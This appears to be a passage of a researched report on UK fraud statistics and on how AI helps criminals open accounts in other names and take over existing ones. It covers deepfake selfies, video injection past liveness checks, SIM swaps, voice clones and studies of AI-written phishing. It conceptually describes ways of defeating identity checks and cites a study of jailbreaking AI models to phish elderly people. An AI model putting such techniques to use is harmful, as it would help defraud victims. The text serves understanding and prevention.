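The denominator is headline crime, which covers theft, robbery, criminal damage, violence, computer misuse and fraud itself, so "all crime" is too broad a description. Headline crime includes domestic violence, but the ONS measures domestic abuse separately because people under-report it to interviewers. It leaves out sexual offences, stalking, harassment, homicide, drug possession and crimes against businesses, including the 519,516 shoplifting offences that the police recorded in the latest year.

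Fraud's share would be considerably lower if the total included the missing crimes against individuals. ONS publishes these as numbers of victims, which can't be added directly to numbers of incidents. About 5.3 million people experienced domestic abuse, sexual victimisation or stalking in the year to March 2026. Adding one incident for each of them would reduce fraud's share to about 30%, although this would count some domestic violence twice.

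Fraud's share of crime has grown partly because other crime has fallen. In the year to March 2017, the first with comparable figures, the survey estimated that fraud made up 3.4 million of 11.2 million incidents, or 30%. The other headline crimes have since fallen from 7.8 million to 5.2 million. If fraud had stayed at 3.4 million, its share would still have risen to about 40%.

### Money lost and money prevented

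UK Finance put fraud losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, fell 5% to £703 million, while losses from authorised push payment fraud rose 19% to £576 million.

Cifas says its members prevented more than £2.4 billion in fraud losses in the same year. Haley's *From stolen identities to hijacked accounts* calls this the highest figure ever recorded and 14% more than the year before. This figure and UK Finance's losses cover different frauds, so comparing them doesn't establish that about two-thirds of attempted fraud failed. UK Finance's losses come from payments, while Cifas has members in 17 sectors, so the Cifas total may include phones that shops never handed over and insurance policies that insurers never issued.

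Cifas does not say how it calculates the £2.4 billion. On its home page, it says members "reported" the sum, which suggests that each organisation supplies its own figure. Yet Cifas' *National Fraud Database*, a web page about the service, calls the £1.8 billion for 2023 an estimate. In *CIFAS Data*, a set of old slides, Wishart shows that Cifas was publishing a similar total, then called "financial benefit", as early as 2006. The total was £848 million in 2008, when members marked 78% of cases as having caused no loss. The slides don't explain how Cifas valued those cases.

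In its account of its work in 2023, Cifas said that one of its services had identified suspicious or fraudulent conduct on products "with a value totalling over £500m". If Cifas also counts a product's full value as the loss prevented, refusing the £5,000 loan in Leeds would count as £5,000 saved. That would overstate the saving if the lender's own checks would have caught the fraud anyway, or if the fraudster then got the money from another lender.

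Cifas said that its members saved £196 for every £1 they paid in subscriptions in 2023. Its *Five Year Strategy* gives the same ratio for 2024, although savings that year were about a sixth higher, at £2.1 billion. Subscriptions may have risen in the same proportion, or Cifas may have reused the older ratio.

UK Finance's own prevention figure is a better comparison for the losses it reports. Its members stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take. UK Finance gives no equivalent figure for authorised payments. Adding the £1.68 billion to Cifas' £2.4 billion would be a mistake, because a bank that belongs to both organisations could report the same blocked fraud to each.

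Estimating losses that never happened is difficult for any organisation. *Measuring fraud prevention savings*, from the Australian government's Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre, says the value of prevention has historically been hard to quantify. The centre worked with Britain's Public Sector Fraud Authority on a common method, but designed it for public bodies.

### Did the other sources also show a rise in 2025?

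All three point to more fraud in 2025. The survey is the strongest evidence. Its results are labelled "year ending June 2026", but each person describes the 12 months before the interview, so they cover frauds between July 2024 and May 2026. If interviews and frauds were spread evenly across the months, about three-quarters of those frauds happened in 2025, and about three-quarters of the frauds in the previous year's results happened in 2024. The 11% increase is therefore close to a comparison of the two calendar years.

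The ONS results for the year to December 2025 match 2025 less closely, because fewer than half of the frauds they cover happened in that year. The increase in those results, from 4.1 million incidents to 4.4 million, was not statistically significant.

UK Finance's cases also rose, by 11%, but 95% of the net increase came from purchases with stolen card details, which the NFD does not normally record. The growth in losses came from authorised payments, especially investment scams, which cost victims £221.5 million, 40% more than in 2024. UK Finance records a loss when the fraud is confirmed, which can be years after the first payment, so some of those scams began before 2025. Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* makes a similar point about its own 31% increase: many victims discovered the fraud only when they checked on their investments.

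Outside evidence on the kinds of fraud that Cifas does record is mixed. UK Finance reports that card ID theft, in which a criminal uses stolen personal information to open or take over a card account, fell by 11% to 103,171 cases. This fits the fall in identity fraud in the NFD better than the rise in takeovers. But unauthorised payments through online, telephone and mobile banking rose by 11% to 37,646 cases, which fits the rise in takeovers.

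The rise in misuse of facility, which drove Cifas' record, is the least supported by other sources. The survey does not measure this type of fraud, and UK Finance has no case type for it. The nearest comparison comes from BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, in their foreword to UK Finance's report. Using BioCatch data from nine British financial institutions, they say reported mule activity rose by 16% in 2025. Cifas' misuse cases rose by 43%, but that category covers much more than muling.

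## How does AI help criminals open accounts in another name?

Opening an account in another name is identity fraud, which made up 54% of the NFD's cases in 2025. Online channels accounted for 86% of identity fraud cases in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Cifas reveals 'staggering' identity fraud rates for UK, Entrust examines global trends* (2025). A firm doesn't see an online applicant's documents in person, so it has to judge from what the applicant sends through a phone or computer.

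In the press release for *Fraudscape 2026*, Cifas says AI enables criminals to create convincing impersonations, fake documents and synthetic identities quickly and in large numbers. How much this helps them depends on which checks a firm uses. In a thorough remote check, the firm compares the applicant's details with credit records, examines a picture of an identity document, compares the face on the document with a selfie, and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Some firms use only some of these checks.

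### Personal details

The first check shows whether a person with the given name, date of birth and address exists, but it reveals little about who is filling in the form. One way to do this check is a soft search, which looks at someone's credit file without being visible to other lenders.

Which?'s *Rise in criminals opening mobile and savings accounts in victims' names* reports that someone opened savings accounts at two banks in the name of Steve Goddard, who had worked in fraud prevention for two decades. The fraudster gave Goddard's home address but different contact details, so most messages about the accounts went to the fraudster. Both banks had run soft searches as part of their identity checks. Goddard found out only because a few letters came by post. One of the banks told him that its account had been used for money muling.

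Elaine, another victim in the same article, received payment demands for an iPhone contract with Virgin Mobile, although she had never been a customer. The company had a photograph of the phone arriving at her front door, but the door in the photograph was white. Elaine had painted it green the year before, and she suspects the picture came from Google Maps.

Neither account includes evidence of AI use. Criminals can buy stolen details or ask victims for them. According to Which?, Cifas describes scam calls in which criminals offer a phone upgrade and collect the details they need for a fraudulent application. Some of the fastest-growing frauds in the first half of 2025 were similarly basic. Cifas reported an 88% rise in public sector fraud, especially driving licence applications that used a victim's previous address. Identity fraud against gambling firms rose by 109%, and some of the criminals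 used the names of dead people.

AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, could submit far more account applications than a person typing them in. According to Calcalist's *The AI fraud case that terrifies banks*, Israeli police suspect a 20-year-old of using such agents to open accounts and order credit cards in strangers' names. Agents would not make stolen details more accurate, though, and a credit search requires only accurate details.

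### The identity document

Forging a physical document takes equipment, and the result has to survive handling. Craig Milligan, a Scottish fraudster who opened accounts under several aliases, hid specialist equipment in his home, according to the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service's *Man who accumulated more than £1million in identity fraud crime jailed*. The National Crime Agency reported an east London case in which two forgers received six years each after a drug trafficker used one of their documents to cross European borders. An online application usually requires only a picture of a document, which is much easier to fake.

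In *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), Yuriy Nazarenko, the Ukrainian who created the fake-ID website OnlyFake, describes spending up to a week editing a single high-quality passport image by hand. To work faster, he made templates, then built a website that filled them in with each customer's details. He added generative AI when it became widely available. The site sold fakes for $15 each, including pictures that looked like phone snapshots of a document lying on a sofa or desk.

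OnlyFake produced at least 10,000 images between about 2021 and 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Customers could order passports from the United States and about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000 documents. Its creator, Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Prosecutors don't mention AI in their announcement, and Nazarenko says he had already automated the work before he added AI.

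A larger competitor, VerifTools, charged as little as $9. Customers uploaded a passport photo, entered false personal information, paid and downloaded the finished image, according to SecurityWeek. That process doesn't require generative AI either. Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested* reports about ninety times as many fake IDs as prosecutors attributed to OnlyFake. A Rotterdam police official said such images help people evade "simpler methods of ID checks".

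AI's more specific contribution is to let people without Nazarenko's skills make convincing changes. Cifas' *How synthetic identities are rewriting the rules of fraud and financial crime* (2026), a guest post by an executive at the identity-checking company ID-Pal, says fraudsters can now swap photographs, generate faces and edit genuine documents in minutes. ID-Pal sells software to detect such changes, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. But the claim is plausible, because Nazarenko's week of work was mostly the same kinds of edit.

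Firms also have few ways to check a document with its issuer. In a December 2024 report, Cifas (2024) and the Royal United Services Institute asked the government to let companies verify government-issued documents. A bank that can't check a passport with the passport office has to rely more on an image of it, and AI makes fake images more convincing.

### The selfie

The next check is meant to link the applicant to the document by comparing the face on the document with a picture of the applicant. The applicant supplies both pictures, so a criminal can alter either one to make the faces match.

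Michael Cross used the first approach. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Banking fraudster sentenced*, he and his co-defendant, Fatima Ali, took genuine passports belonging to customers of banks and a pension company, replaced the photographs with their own, and uploaded selfies and videos. Cross made 90 applications and Ali made five, causing losses of about £59,000 and potential losses of another £119,000. A court convicted them in October 2023, and Cross received three years in prison.

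The prosecutors do not mention AI, and Cross had little need for it because his selfies showed a real man whose face matched the passport photograph. If a firm misses the altered photograph, neither comparing it with a selfie nor testing for a live person will reveal the fraud.

A Dutch case shows the second approach carried out with AI. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports the trial of a man who opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO, a bank that asks new customers for a selfie and a photo of their identity document. He submitted doctored images of his own face with the stolen documents. Some of the documents came from social media. Others came from people who answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and, when asked, sent copies of their passports and pay slips. According to the security firm Brightside, the flat did not exist.

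The scheme came to light because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. ABN AMRO then investigated and found the rest of the scheme. The defendant told the court he knew nothing about any deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely. However, several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. Van Dijke (2026) reported in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* that by June he had been sentenced to two and a half years in prison.

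In principle, this approach leaves the document unaltered, so a careful examination of it finds nothing wrong. Dutch prosecutors also charged the man with forgery, so he may have altered some documents as well. They wanted him to pay the bank only €6,240, or about €136 per account. That sum may understate the harm, because criminals can also use an account in a stranger's name to receive money from other crimes.

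Members of a Hong Kong group combined the two approaches by merging their own faces with the photographs on stolen identity cards. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, says police arrested eight people in April 2025. The group had used 21 cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, and about 30 succeeded. That success rate comes from a single group, so it can't be applied to banks in general, and it doesn't show how many applications would have succeeded with the cruder method that Cross used.

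In Britain too, deepfakes have led to a prosecution. Two men received 27-month sentences in March 2026 for their part in a scheme linked to overseas romance fraudsters, according to *Basingstoke man jailed after using deepfake technology to launder money* (McGachy, 2026). The scheme used deepfakes to deceive victims, not to pass a bank's identity check and open accounts.

### Is a live person there?

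If a selfie check accepts any photograph, a criminal can easily pass it with a picture of the person they are impersonating. Many systems therefore include a liveness test, which is meant to confirm that a living person is taking part at that moment. The test may detect signs that the camera is filming a photograph or a screen, or require the applicant to do something unexpected, such as turn their head.

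Before generative AI, a criminal with only a photograph of the victim had trouble meeting a request to move on camera. A photograph doesn't move, and an old video of the victim probably won't show the right movement at the right time. The criminal could appear on camera himself, as Cross did, but then he had to alter the document. AI gives him two other options. It can turn a still photograph into a moving, speaking face, or it can place the victim's face over the criminal's, so that the victim's face appears to turn when he turns his head.

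The criminal still has to get the fake face into the bank's system. In a presentation attack, he shows it to the camera, for instance by holding up a print or playing a video on another screen. The camera may record reflections, a visible edge or the texture of a display. A liveness test can catch the attack by these signs, even if the face is flawless.

In an injection attack, software bypasses the camera and feeds false video into the checking system as though the phone or computer had just filmed it. A test that looks for a print or second screen in front of the lens won't detect the attack, because neither was there. In a guest post for Cifas, ID-Pal makes this point about systems that rely solely on detecting presentation attacks.

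Injection does not itself require AI, since a criminal could feed in an ordinary recording of the victim. But a recording can't follow a new instruction, such as a request to move. With a face swap, a real person can follow the instruction while looking like the victim. Injecting that video also avoids the signs that a camera is filming a screen. The firm then needs some way to tell where the video came from, or to find faults in the face itself.

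The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools and related ways of injecting video. Many of the tools were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person in real time convincingly enough to undermine remote identity checks. The tools' average quality matters little, because criminals can choose the best one.

The Israeli case may show this kind of attack in use. A police officer told the court that banks there asked applicants to film themselves live, take a selfie, photograph their identity card and confirm that nobody else would hold the account. Police suspect that the 20-year-old obtained leaked images of identity cards and used AI to animate the faces on them for the video and selfie checks. About 120 people had complained, and investigators estimated the thefts at hundreds of thousands of shekels. The judge found reasonable suspicion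 for the allegations when extending the man's detention, and his lawyer said the investigation was still preliminary.

### Can people or software spot the fakes?

A firm may pass doubtful applications to staff for review. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) argues that human review is no longer reliable against deepfake videos and images. It cites a 2025 experiment in *Scientific Reports*, in which participants correctly identified an AI-generated voice only about 60% of the time. When they compared an AI-generated voice with the real voice it imitated, they judged the two to be the same about 80% of the time.

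Those results are relevant where an applicant has to speak in a recording. They are weaker evidence about faces, and they don't measure how well a trained reviewer does with a whole application. A reviewer can also see the document, the address and the phone number, and may notice that two of them don't match. The fraud in ABN AMRO's case was discovered because a man's face appeared with a woman's document, which took no expertise to spot. But a fake that deceived everyone would not have reached a court, so prosecutions probably make the fakes look less convincing than they are.

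Software can examine details that people overlook, such as unnatural blending where a swapped face meets the real jawline. But developers train detectors on known fakes, and a detector that scores well on those may miss fakes from tools it wasn't trained on.

Sellers of these products often don't give buyers enough information to judge this for themselves. In its post for Cifas, ID-Pal says that testing has shown "extremely high accuracy" for its document checks, but it gives no error rate and doesn't say who did the testing. iProov, which competes in the same broad market, dismisses vendors' claims as marketing unless an independent, accredited test supports them. That standard is sound, and it also applies to iProov's suggestion that checks like those it sells would have caught the Dutch fraudster.

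### Stolen, invented and sold identities

The selfie and liveness checks pose different problems depending on where the identity came from.

| Identity | Whose is it? | What does the criminal lack? | Is AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | A real person who knows nothing about the application | The victim's face, and often the document | No, but it helps with selfie and video checks |
| Synthetic | Nobody, though some details may be real | A credit history, a document and a face | No, but it helps with the document and face |
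| Sold | A real person who has agreed to hand it over | Nothing, if the seller cooperates throughout | No |

People often confuse synthetic identities with impersonation. Police in the Israeli case described the animated faces as "synthetic identities", but the faces and names belonged to real people, which makes the alleged crime impersonation. *Synthetic identity fraud* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, also distinguishes synthetic identities from deepfakes. The two can overlap when a criminal using an invented identity has to submit a selfie, because AI can generate a face that belongs to no real person.

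In ID-Pal's example, a criminal creates a synthetic identity by combining a real National Insurance number with a false name, address or date of birth, then gradually builds up a financial history. After months or years, the invented person may look like an ordinary customer when applying for credit. AI can help produce the paperwork and maintain many such profiles at once, but it can't quickly create a credit history that takes years to build. Stephen Dalton of Cifas said in March 2026 that he expected criminals to make more use of AI to build credible, long-term profiles.

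Long-running false identities also existed well before generative AI. Milligan's aliases included two dead men, and the accounts that investigators examined received £1,092,998 between May 2012 and January 2025. Those two identities were stolen rather than synthetic, but they had the same advantage as invented ones, because the supposed customer would never complain.

Cases of invented identity, which Cifas members file under "false identity", fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, mainly in banking and telecoms. Yet Cifas' report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says that intelligence "continues to indicate growing concerns around synthetic identities". Both could be true, because no victim reports a synthetic identity. A firm may never discover it, and a lender may write off the unpaid loan as an ordinary bad debt. Better fakes would then reduce filings, but so would fewer attempts,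 and investigators' concern is not enough to show which explains the fall.

Criminals who buy an identity from its owner avoid most of the technical difficulty. Cifas warned in August 2025 that people were handing over their own credentials, typically after being promised an attractive financial opportunity, and might become liable for loans that criminals took out in their names. The seller's name matches the credit file and the passport is authentic. If the seller also takes the selfie and follows the instructions on the screen, they pass the liveness test because they are a real person and the one on the passport. The buyer would need a deepfake only if the bank asked for another selfie later and the seller had stopped cooperating.

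Cifas announced this warning under the headline "AI fuels surge in identity fraud, as people sell their personal information". The headline is misleading because identity fraud filings were falling at the time, and because buying a genuine identity is largely an alternative to faking one with AI.

When people sell their identities, it also becomes harder to decide who is responsible for a fraud. If a fraudulent application includes a genuine passport and a matching selfie, the bank has good grounds to suspect the person they belong to. Barclays relied partly on such evidence against the man who denied making a mortgage application. It can expose a seller who later claims to be a victim. But as AI gets better at reproducing people's faces, an innocent victim's application will look more like a seller's, and a matching selfie should count less against the person in it.

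## How does AI help criminals take over existing accounts?

A criminal who takes over an existing account needs no forged passport or deepfake selfie, because the real customer passed the identity checks when opening it. The account also has a history, which makes fraud on it harder for a bank to detect, as Archer points out.

A takeover typically has four stages. The criminal obtains someone's login details, tries them, gets past the security code that many companies text to the customer's phone, and changes the account's contact details and alerts so that the owner doesn't notice. In its press release for *Fraudscape 2026*, Cifas says criminals use AI to improve their messages and to automate login attempts. These uses help with the first two stages, much of which criminals had already automated before generative AI arrived.

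### Stolen passwords

Criminals get login details mainly from data breaches, in which hackers copy a company's customer records, and from phishing, in which a message that seems to come from a trusted organisation leads people to a fake website. Rowe reports that phishing was the most common way to take over accounts in 2024. Cifas members described high-quality copies of real websites, and fake LinkedIn accounts that criminals used to deceive people over long periods.

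Many people reuse passwords, so a password leaked from one company may open accounts elsewhere. In credential stuffing, a program tries leaked usernames and passwords on other companies' login pages. If a woman uses the same password for her gym and an online shop, and the gym's customer records leak, a criminal may get into her shopping account without ever contacting her. This doesn't require AI, because the program only repeats a simple action very quickly.

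In *UK fraud reports in 2025 reach record-breaking high*, a consumer guide from the comparison site MoneySuperMarket, Hempsted (2026) writes that AI tools can analyse patterns, collect breached data and automate rapid login attempts. AI could plausibly help with the first two. A language model could match one person's details across several untidy files, which is tedious for a human. But ordinary software already made rapid login attempts, and neither Hempsted nor Cifas measures how much the attacks have improved.

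Takeovers of online shopping accounts fell 62% in the first half of 2025. Archer attributes the fall to better controls against credential stuffing and against brute-force attacks, in which software guesses one password after another. Criminals already had generative AI by then, so it apparently didn't get them past the improved controls. The 84% rise a year later may mean that they have since found a way round, but Cifas does not explain how they got into those accounts.

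### Do AI-written messages persuade more people?

AI could improve phishing by writing more fluently or tailoring each message to its recipient. Tailored attacks, known as spear phishing, used to require someone to research every target by hand.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The first group received ordinary spam, toned down until email providers let it through. Human experts wrote the second group an invitation to join a research project, tailored to the group as a whole. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an individual email. The fourth group received similar emails,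 but a person could correct them before they were sent.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, which tested about 7,700 people as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address and read the first five results. AI models running on the researchers' own computers then turned the results into a profile and an email.

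| Email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, corrected by a person | 56% | Not tested |

The smaller experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so its apparent finding that AI matches human experts is uncertain. For a measured click rate of 54%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Both kinds of tailored email still did far better than the spam. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the same click rates in a journal in June 2026, in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, but the emails were sent in 2024.

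In the larger experiment, people were clearly better than AI at tailoring emails, but AI-tailored emails still got more than twice the click rate of generic ones. The factor is 2.74 in the paper and 2.4 in BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from the Berlin research institute where two of the authors work. The advantage was similar whether people or AI had written the generic emails, which suggests that it came from the personal details and that fluent writing added little.

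AI also makes it cheaper to find those details. When Heiding and colleagues researched four targets and wrote the emails by hand, they took about 34 minutes per target. At that speed, one person would need about three years of full-time work to tailor emails to 10,000 people. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of their automated emails at about $0.03 each, or $300 for 10,000. At that price, a criminal might well target ordinary shoppers who would never have been worth half an hour of research, even if a human would have written better emails.

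These savings depend on finding information about the target. Czybik and colleagues found usable public information for only 3,310 people, fewer than half, although universities often publish their employees' work online. Searching for an ordinary bank customer's email address would probably turn up less. But criminals can also buy breached records that no search engine would find, and a message doesn't need to contain much personal information. In the study, people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often.

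BIFOLD gives several reasons why real attacks might work better than those in the experiment. The researchers used simple AI models, and the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study. Stronger models have since become available. Human-written emails had a higher rate, but this doesn't show that AI will match it.

Cifas finds that people aged 61 and over are the most frequent victims of takeovers, which is another reason to be careful about applying results from universities to the general public. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They sent each volunteer one to three AI-written emails, 268 in all, including one that offered a free coffee at a charity event. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked. One was an 85-year-old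 retired physician who said that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

The study had no group that received emails written by people, so it can't show that AI made the messages more persuasive. Its emails were also much less personal than those sent to the university participants, so the lower click rate doesn't mean that older people are harder to deceive. The volunteers also knew that they had joined a study about emails, and receiving several messages within a few days may have made them wary.

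### From a click to a lost account

The twelve people Heiding and Lermen describe as "compromised" had only clicked a link and opened a web page. To take over an account through an ordinary phishing page, a criminal also needs the person to enter a password, and must then get past any further checks.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) suggests that many people who click on a phishing email stop before entering their login details. It covers 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an employer sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and early 2020. Recipients clicked in 12.5% of cases. In the campaigns that asked for login details, they entered them in 3% of cases. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the click rate also covers campaigns that did not ask for details.

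If the same proportion applied to the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, 1,000 generic emails would produce 39 clicks and about nine passwords, while 1,000 AI-tailored emails would produce 100 clicks and about 24 passwords. The real gap could be larger, since a message that persuades people to click may also make them more willing to type in a password. Some of the passwords would be useless without a security code.

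Criminals can also use credential stuffing to get into an account, even if its owner never opens a suspicious email.

### Why phone accounts are the main target

A criminal can try to get past a security code by persuading the victim to read it out or by taking control of the phone number that receives it. Someone who controls a person's number may be able to enter their bank, email and shopping accounts, which makes phone accounts valuable to criminals. According to Archer, criminals also want phone accounts because a mobile contract makes it easy to order expensive handsets, which sell quickly.

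Mobile phone accounts made up 48% of takeovers in 2024, according to Cifas. In the first half of 2025, the telecoms sector accounted for 69% of takeovers, up from 40% a year earlier. Payment Expert reports that communications accounts were still the most common target in the first half of 2026, although takeovers of plastic cards rose 59% to 5,911, faster than takeovers overall.

In a SIM swap, the criminal gets the mobile network to transfer the victim's number to his own SIM card or eSIM (a digital SIM), and the victim's phone loses its connection. *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, Cavaglieri's article for the consumer organisation Which?, reports that criminals can attempt this by phone or in a shop but now mostly do so online.

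Many of the attacks begin with the victim's email. Criminals broke into the email of Ian, one of Cavaglieri's interviewees, and used it to take control of his phone number. Meanwhile, someone claiming to work for Vodafone's fraud department called him, probably to keep him on the line. The criminals stole £500 from his bank account and spent more than £2,500 on Apple equipment through his PayPal account.

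Another victim, whom Cavaglieri calls Beth, was a customer of Lebara. Criminals contacted the company through its online chat and repeatedly failed security questions, but an adviser eventually removed Beth's email address from the account. When she asked about a message confirming a SIM swap she had not requested, Lebara told her it was a glitch. The criminals got into two bank accounts and her PayPal account and spent about £3,500, which she later got back.

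There is no sign of AI in either case. Ian's email account lacked a second security check, and the criminals who targeted Beth kept trying. This kind of weakness was not new. Thomson Reuters describes a 2020 Princeton University study of five American prepaid phone companies, in which 80% of first attempts at a SIM swap succeeded. Where checks are that weak, AI can do little to improve the success rate of a single attempt, but it could help criminals make more attempts, for instance by conducting many online chats at once.

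### What does "up 402%" mean?

Cifas has reported that unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 1,055% in 2024, 38% in 2025, and 402% in the first half of 2026. The case counts show a different pattern from the almost uninterrupted rapid growth that these percentages suggest.

| Period | Unauthorised SIM swaps | Published increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | |
| 2024 | Almost 3,000, later 3,645 | 1,055% |
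| First half of 2025 | About 820 (estimate) | |
| Second half of 2025 | About 4,240 (estimate) | |
| First half of 2026 | 4,109 | 402% on the first half of 2025 |

An increase of 402% means that the new figure is 5.02 times the old one. Infosecurity Magazine gives the count for the first half of 2026 as 4,109, so the count a year earlier was about 820:

4,109 ÷ 5.02 ≈ 820

Which? (2026) reports that Cifas counted 5,058 cases in the whole of 2025. Subtracting the first half leaves the second:

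5,058 − 820 ≈ 4,240

The first half of 2026 therefore had about 3% fewer cases than the six months before it. The large increase came in the second half of 2025, and the 402% figure is high because there were so few cases in the first half of that year.

This is an estimate, because it combines figures that Cifas published at different times. Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) gave the 2024 total as "nearly 3,000", but by the following year Cifas was using 3,645. Applying the 38% increase to the earlier total gives about 4,140 cases for 2025, with about 3,320 in the second half, which would mean that cases rose by nearly a quarter in the first half of 2026. The count of 5,058 is the better starting point because it does not depend on the rounded 2024 total. But if Cifas later revises the 2026 figure upwards by a similar proportion, the small fall will become a rise of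 nearly a fifth. None of these calculations gives anything close to a fivefold increase over six months.

The estimate of 820 also fits another of Cifas's figures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, SIM swaps grew from 2% to 10% of "all filings", which seems to mean all takeovers. The 4,109 SIM swaps in the first half of 2026 were 10% of takeovers but less than 2% of the 220,000 cases in the NFD. A year earlier, 820 would have been about 2% of the 38,000 takeovers.

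The low figure for the first half of 2025 is harder to explain. An average six months in 2024 had about 1,820 SIM-swap cases, more than twice as many, and takeovers of telecoms accounts as a whole were rising steeply. Archer wrote in August 2025 that the scale of SIM swapping had surprised him, which would be odd if it had just fallen by more than half. Some networks may have filed cases late or under another reason. A few large companies handle most British mobile numbers, so a change in one company's filing could move the national figure considerably.

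The 1,055% increase also starts from a small number. Cavaglieri, in *Sim-swap scammers exploit weak email security, warns Which?*, gives the 2023 count as 289, so every additional 289 cases adds 100 percentage points. None of the published 2024 totals produces exactly 1,055% from that base, so Cifas may have revised the 2023 figure too.

Victims' reports of SIM swaps grew much more slowly. Cavaglieri obtained Action Fraud figures that show a 129% rise between 2023 and 2024, with reported losses up 26% to £5.4 million. SIM swapping was clearly increasing, but the difference between 129% and the NFD's 1,055% suggests that much of the NFD's growth came from phone companies filing cases they would previously have left out.

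The counts also suggest that criminals take over most phone accounts for reasons other than intercepting codes. The estimated 820 SIM swaps in the first half of 2025 were just 3% of the 26,166 telecoms takeovers that Archer reports. Most of the others may have been attempts to obtain handsets. Cifas reported that unauthorised upgrades, in which a criminal orders a new phone on someone else's contract, rose by 96% in 2024. SIM swaps' share of takeovers had grown by 2026, but only to one in ten.

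### Cloned voices on the telephone

Criminals can also phone a company and pretend to be the customer to try to get past security. Rowe reports that businesses had told Cifas about "voice-overs" answering security questions, and Which? reports a more recent warning from Cifas that criminals use deepfake audio to fool call centres. Neither gives a number of cases.

Listening studies suggest that call-centre staff would struggle to recognise a good voice clone. The experiment that Security Management cited comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI voices sound more human than real ones, as researchers had found with some AI-generated faces. It found no such effect for voice clones, though they did sound realistic.

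For a daughter who knows her father's voice, the worrying result is that participants in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. A call-centre worker has usually never spoken to the customer, so the more relevant result is that participants recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Even that figure may overstate how well employees would do, because people in an experiment are listening for fakes and a busy employee is not. But a real call also gives the employee more to work with than a recording does, because the caller has to answer unexpected questions correctly and without long pauses.

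For the same reason, a criminal often doesn't need a clone. Someone phoned O2 pretending to be Caterina, another of the victims Cavaglieri interviewed, and had her number moved to an eSIM. The caller already knew a lot about her, because criminals had broken into her email and her online O2 account. If the employee didn't know Caterina's voice, imitating it would have helped little. A clone would be more useful to a man impersonating a woman, or against software that compares a caller's voice with a stored recording. Neither listening study tested how often a clone would defeat such software.

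White (2025), in *CIFAS Fraudscape*, reports that criminals carried out 68% of account takeovers online in the first half of 2025, which leaves at most 32% for phone calls, shops and other methods. White works for Smartnumbers, which sells fraud protection to call centres, and argues that many online takeovers start with a call to a call centre, where criminals steal or check personal details, especially through automated menus. If he is right, phone security is more important than the 32% suggests, but this would not make voice cloning more important, because automated menus don't identify customers by voice.

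### Staying unnoticed

A SIM swap gives the criminal little time, because the victim's phone stops working. Sarah, a Giffgaff customer whom Cavaglieri interviewed, replied quickly to a text about a transfer she had not requested. Within an hour her phone had stopped working, and the criminals then got into her Amazon, Argos, eBay and Nectar accounts. Giffgaff took eight hours to respond, but her bank had already blocked her card when the criminals tried to buy iPhones.

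Other takeovers can go on much longer. Cifas reports that criminals turn off alerts and change account details gradually. A new phone number, address and password would look suspicious if they were all added in one afternoon, but might look like a customer's routine updates if spread over several weeks. With alerts off, the owner may not learn of a purchase until they check a statement. In online retail, Cifas says, criminals often change account details or redirect orders to another address.

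Anyone who has logged in can change these settings by hand. Cifas mentions the stealthier tactics in the same sentence as criminals' use of AI, but gives no example of AI carrying them out. An AI agent could plausibly keep track of hundreds of stolen accounts and space out the changes to each. But a fairly simple program could also make changes on a schedule, so gradual changes to an account don't by themselves show that criminals used AI.

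## How much of the recorded fraud involved AI?

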